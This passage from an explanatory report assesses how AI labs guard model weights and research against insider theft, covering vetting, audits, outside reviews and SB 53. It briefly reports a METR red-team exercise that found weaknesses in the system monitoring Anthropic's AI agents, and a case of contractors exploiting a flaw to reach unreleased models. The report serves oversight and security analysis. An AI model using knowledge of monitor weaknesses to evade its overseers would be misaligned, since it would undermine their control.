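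Anthropic lets outside reviewers see almost everything under a duty of confidentiality. It may divide a report among several reviewers, which protects secrets better but could mean that no outsider sees the whole report. Legal protection for whistleblowers also helps. Anthropic, which endorsed California's AI safety law, SB 53, says the law protects employees who report violations of its requirements or serious dangers to the public.

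Vetting may exclude foreign engineers, on whom American AI companies depend heavily. A company that treated relatives in China as a warning sign would turn away many honest applicants, much as Yang thinks the China Initiative drove away scientists.

An employer can vet people without considering their nationality, by asking everyone who wants the most sensitive access about outside jobs, companies they own and money from foreign governments. The tiers in the draft level 5 standard would also let a company reserve its most intrusive checks for a small number of posts.

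Even good vetting would have missed some of these engineers. Ding began writing to a recruiter in China more than a year after Google hired him. Vetting had a better chance of catching Gong, who had been applying to Chinese talent plans for years before he joined HRL. But the evidence was in his private email, so HRL would have had to rely on him to disclose it.

### What outsiders have checked

No published review appears to have tested whether an employee could get weights or research out of any of these five companies. Anthropic's 2024 plans included hiring outside specialists to simulate an insider attack, which is the right kind of test, but it has not published results.

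Anthropic says it has tried to align its security broadly with recognised standards, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Auditors for such standards check that suitable controls exist and that staff follow them. An audit is useful evidence that a company does what it says, but it doesn't show that the controls would stop an engineer who knows how they work.

The evaluation organisation METR has examined other claims by Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether AI was close to automating research, partly using non-public evidence. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. That exercise is the closest thing to an outside test of internal monitoring at any of the five companies, though the system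 monitors AI agents rather than people.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers models that can automate AI research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve the choice of reviewers, can also request one. Reviewers must have experience testing AI models for dangerous abilities, but they don't need experience catching spies. A separate yearly review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

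Government checks are also mostly about the models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the US Commerce Department test unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Testing a model's capabilities does not reveal who could steal it. When a congressman asked OpenAI for logs of the incidents involving its models, the company did not provide them, and Casar (2026) called its response insufficient.

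SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them if they don't follow it. Anthropic says its framework covers how it protects model weights. But each company writes its own framework, so the law adds little protection when a framework contains few commitments.

Real incidents can also test a company's claims. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling firms were using its models without permission, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which for about two weeks also worked for Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning this, and says nobody took any weights. The controls on weights may have held, but the company learned of the misuse from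 a tip, as Google did with Ding.
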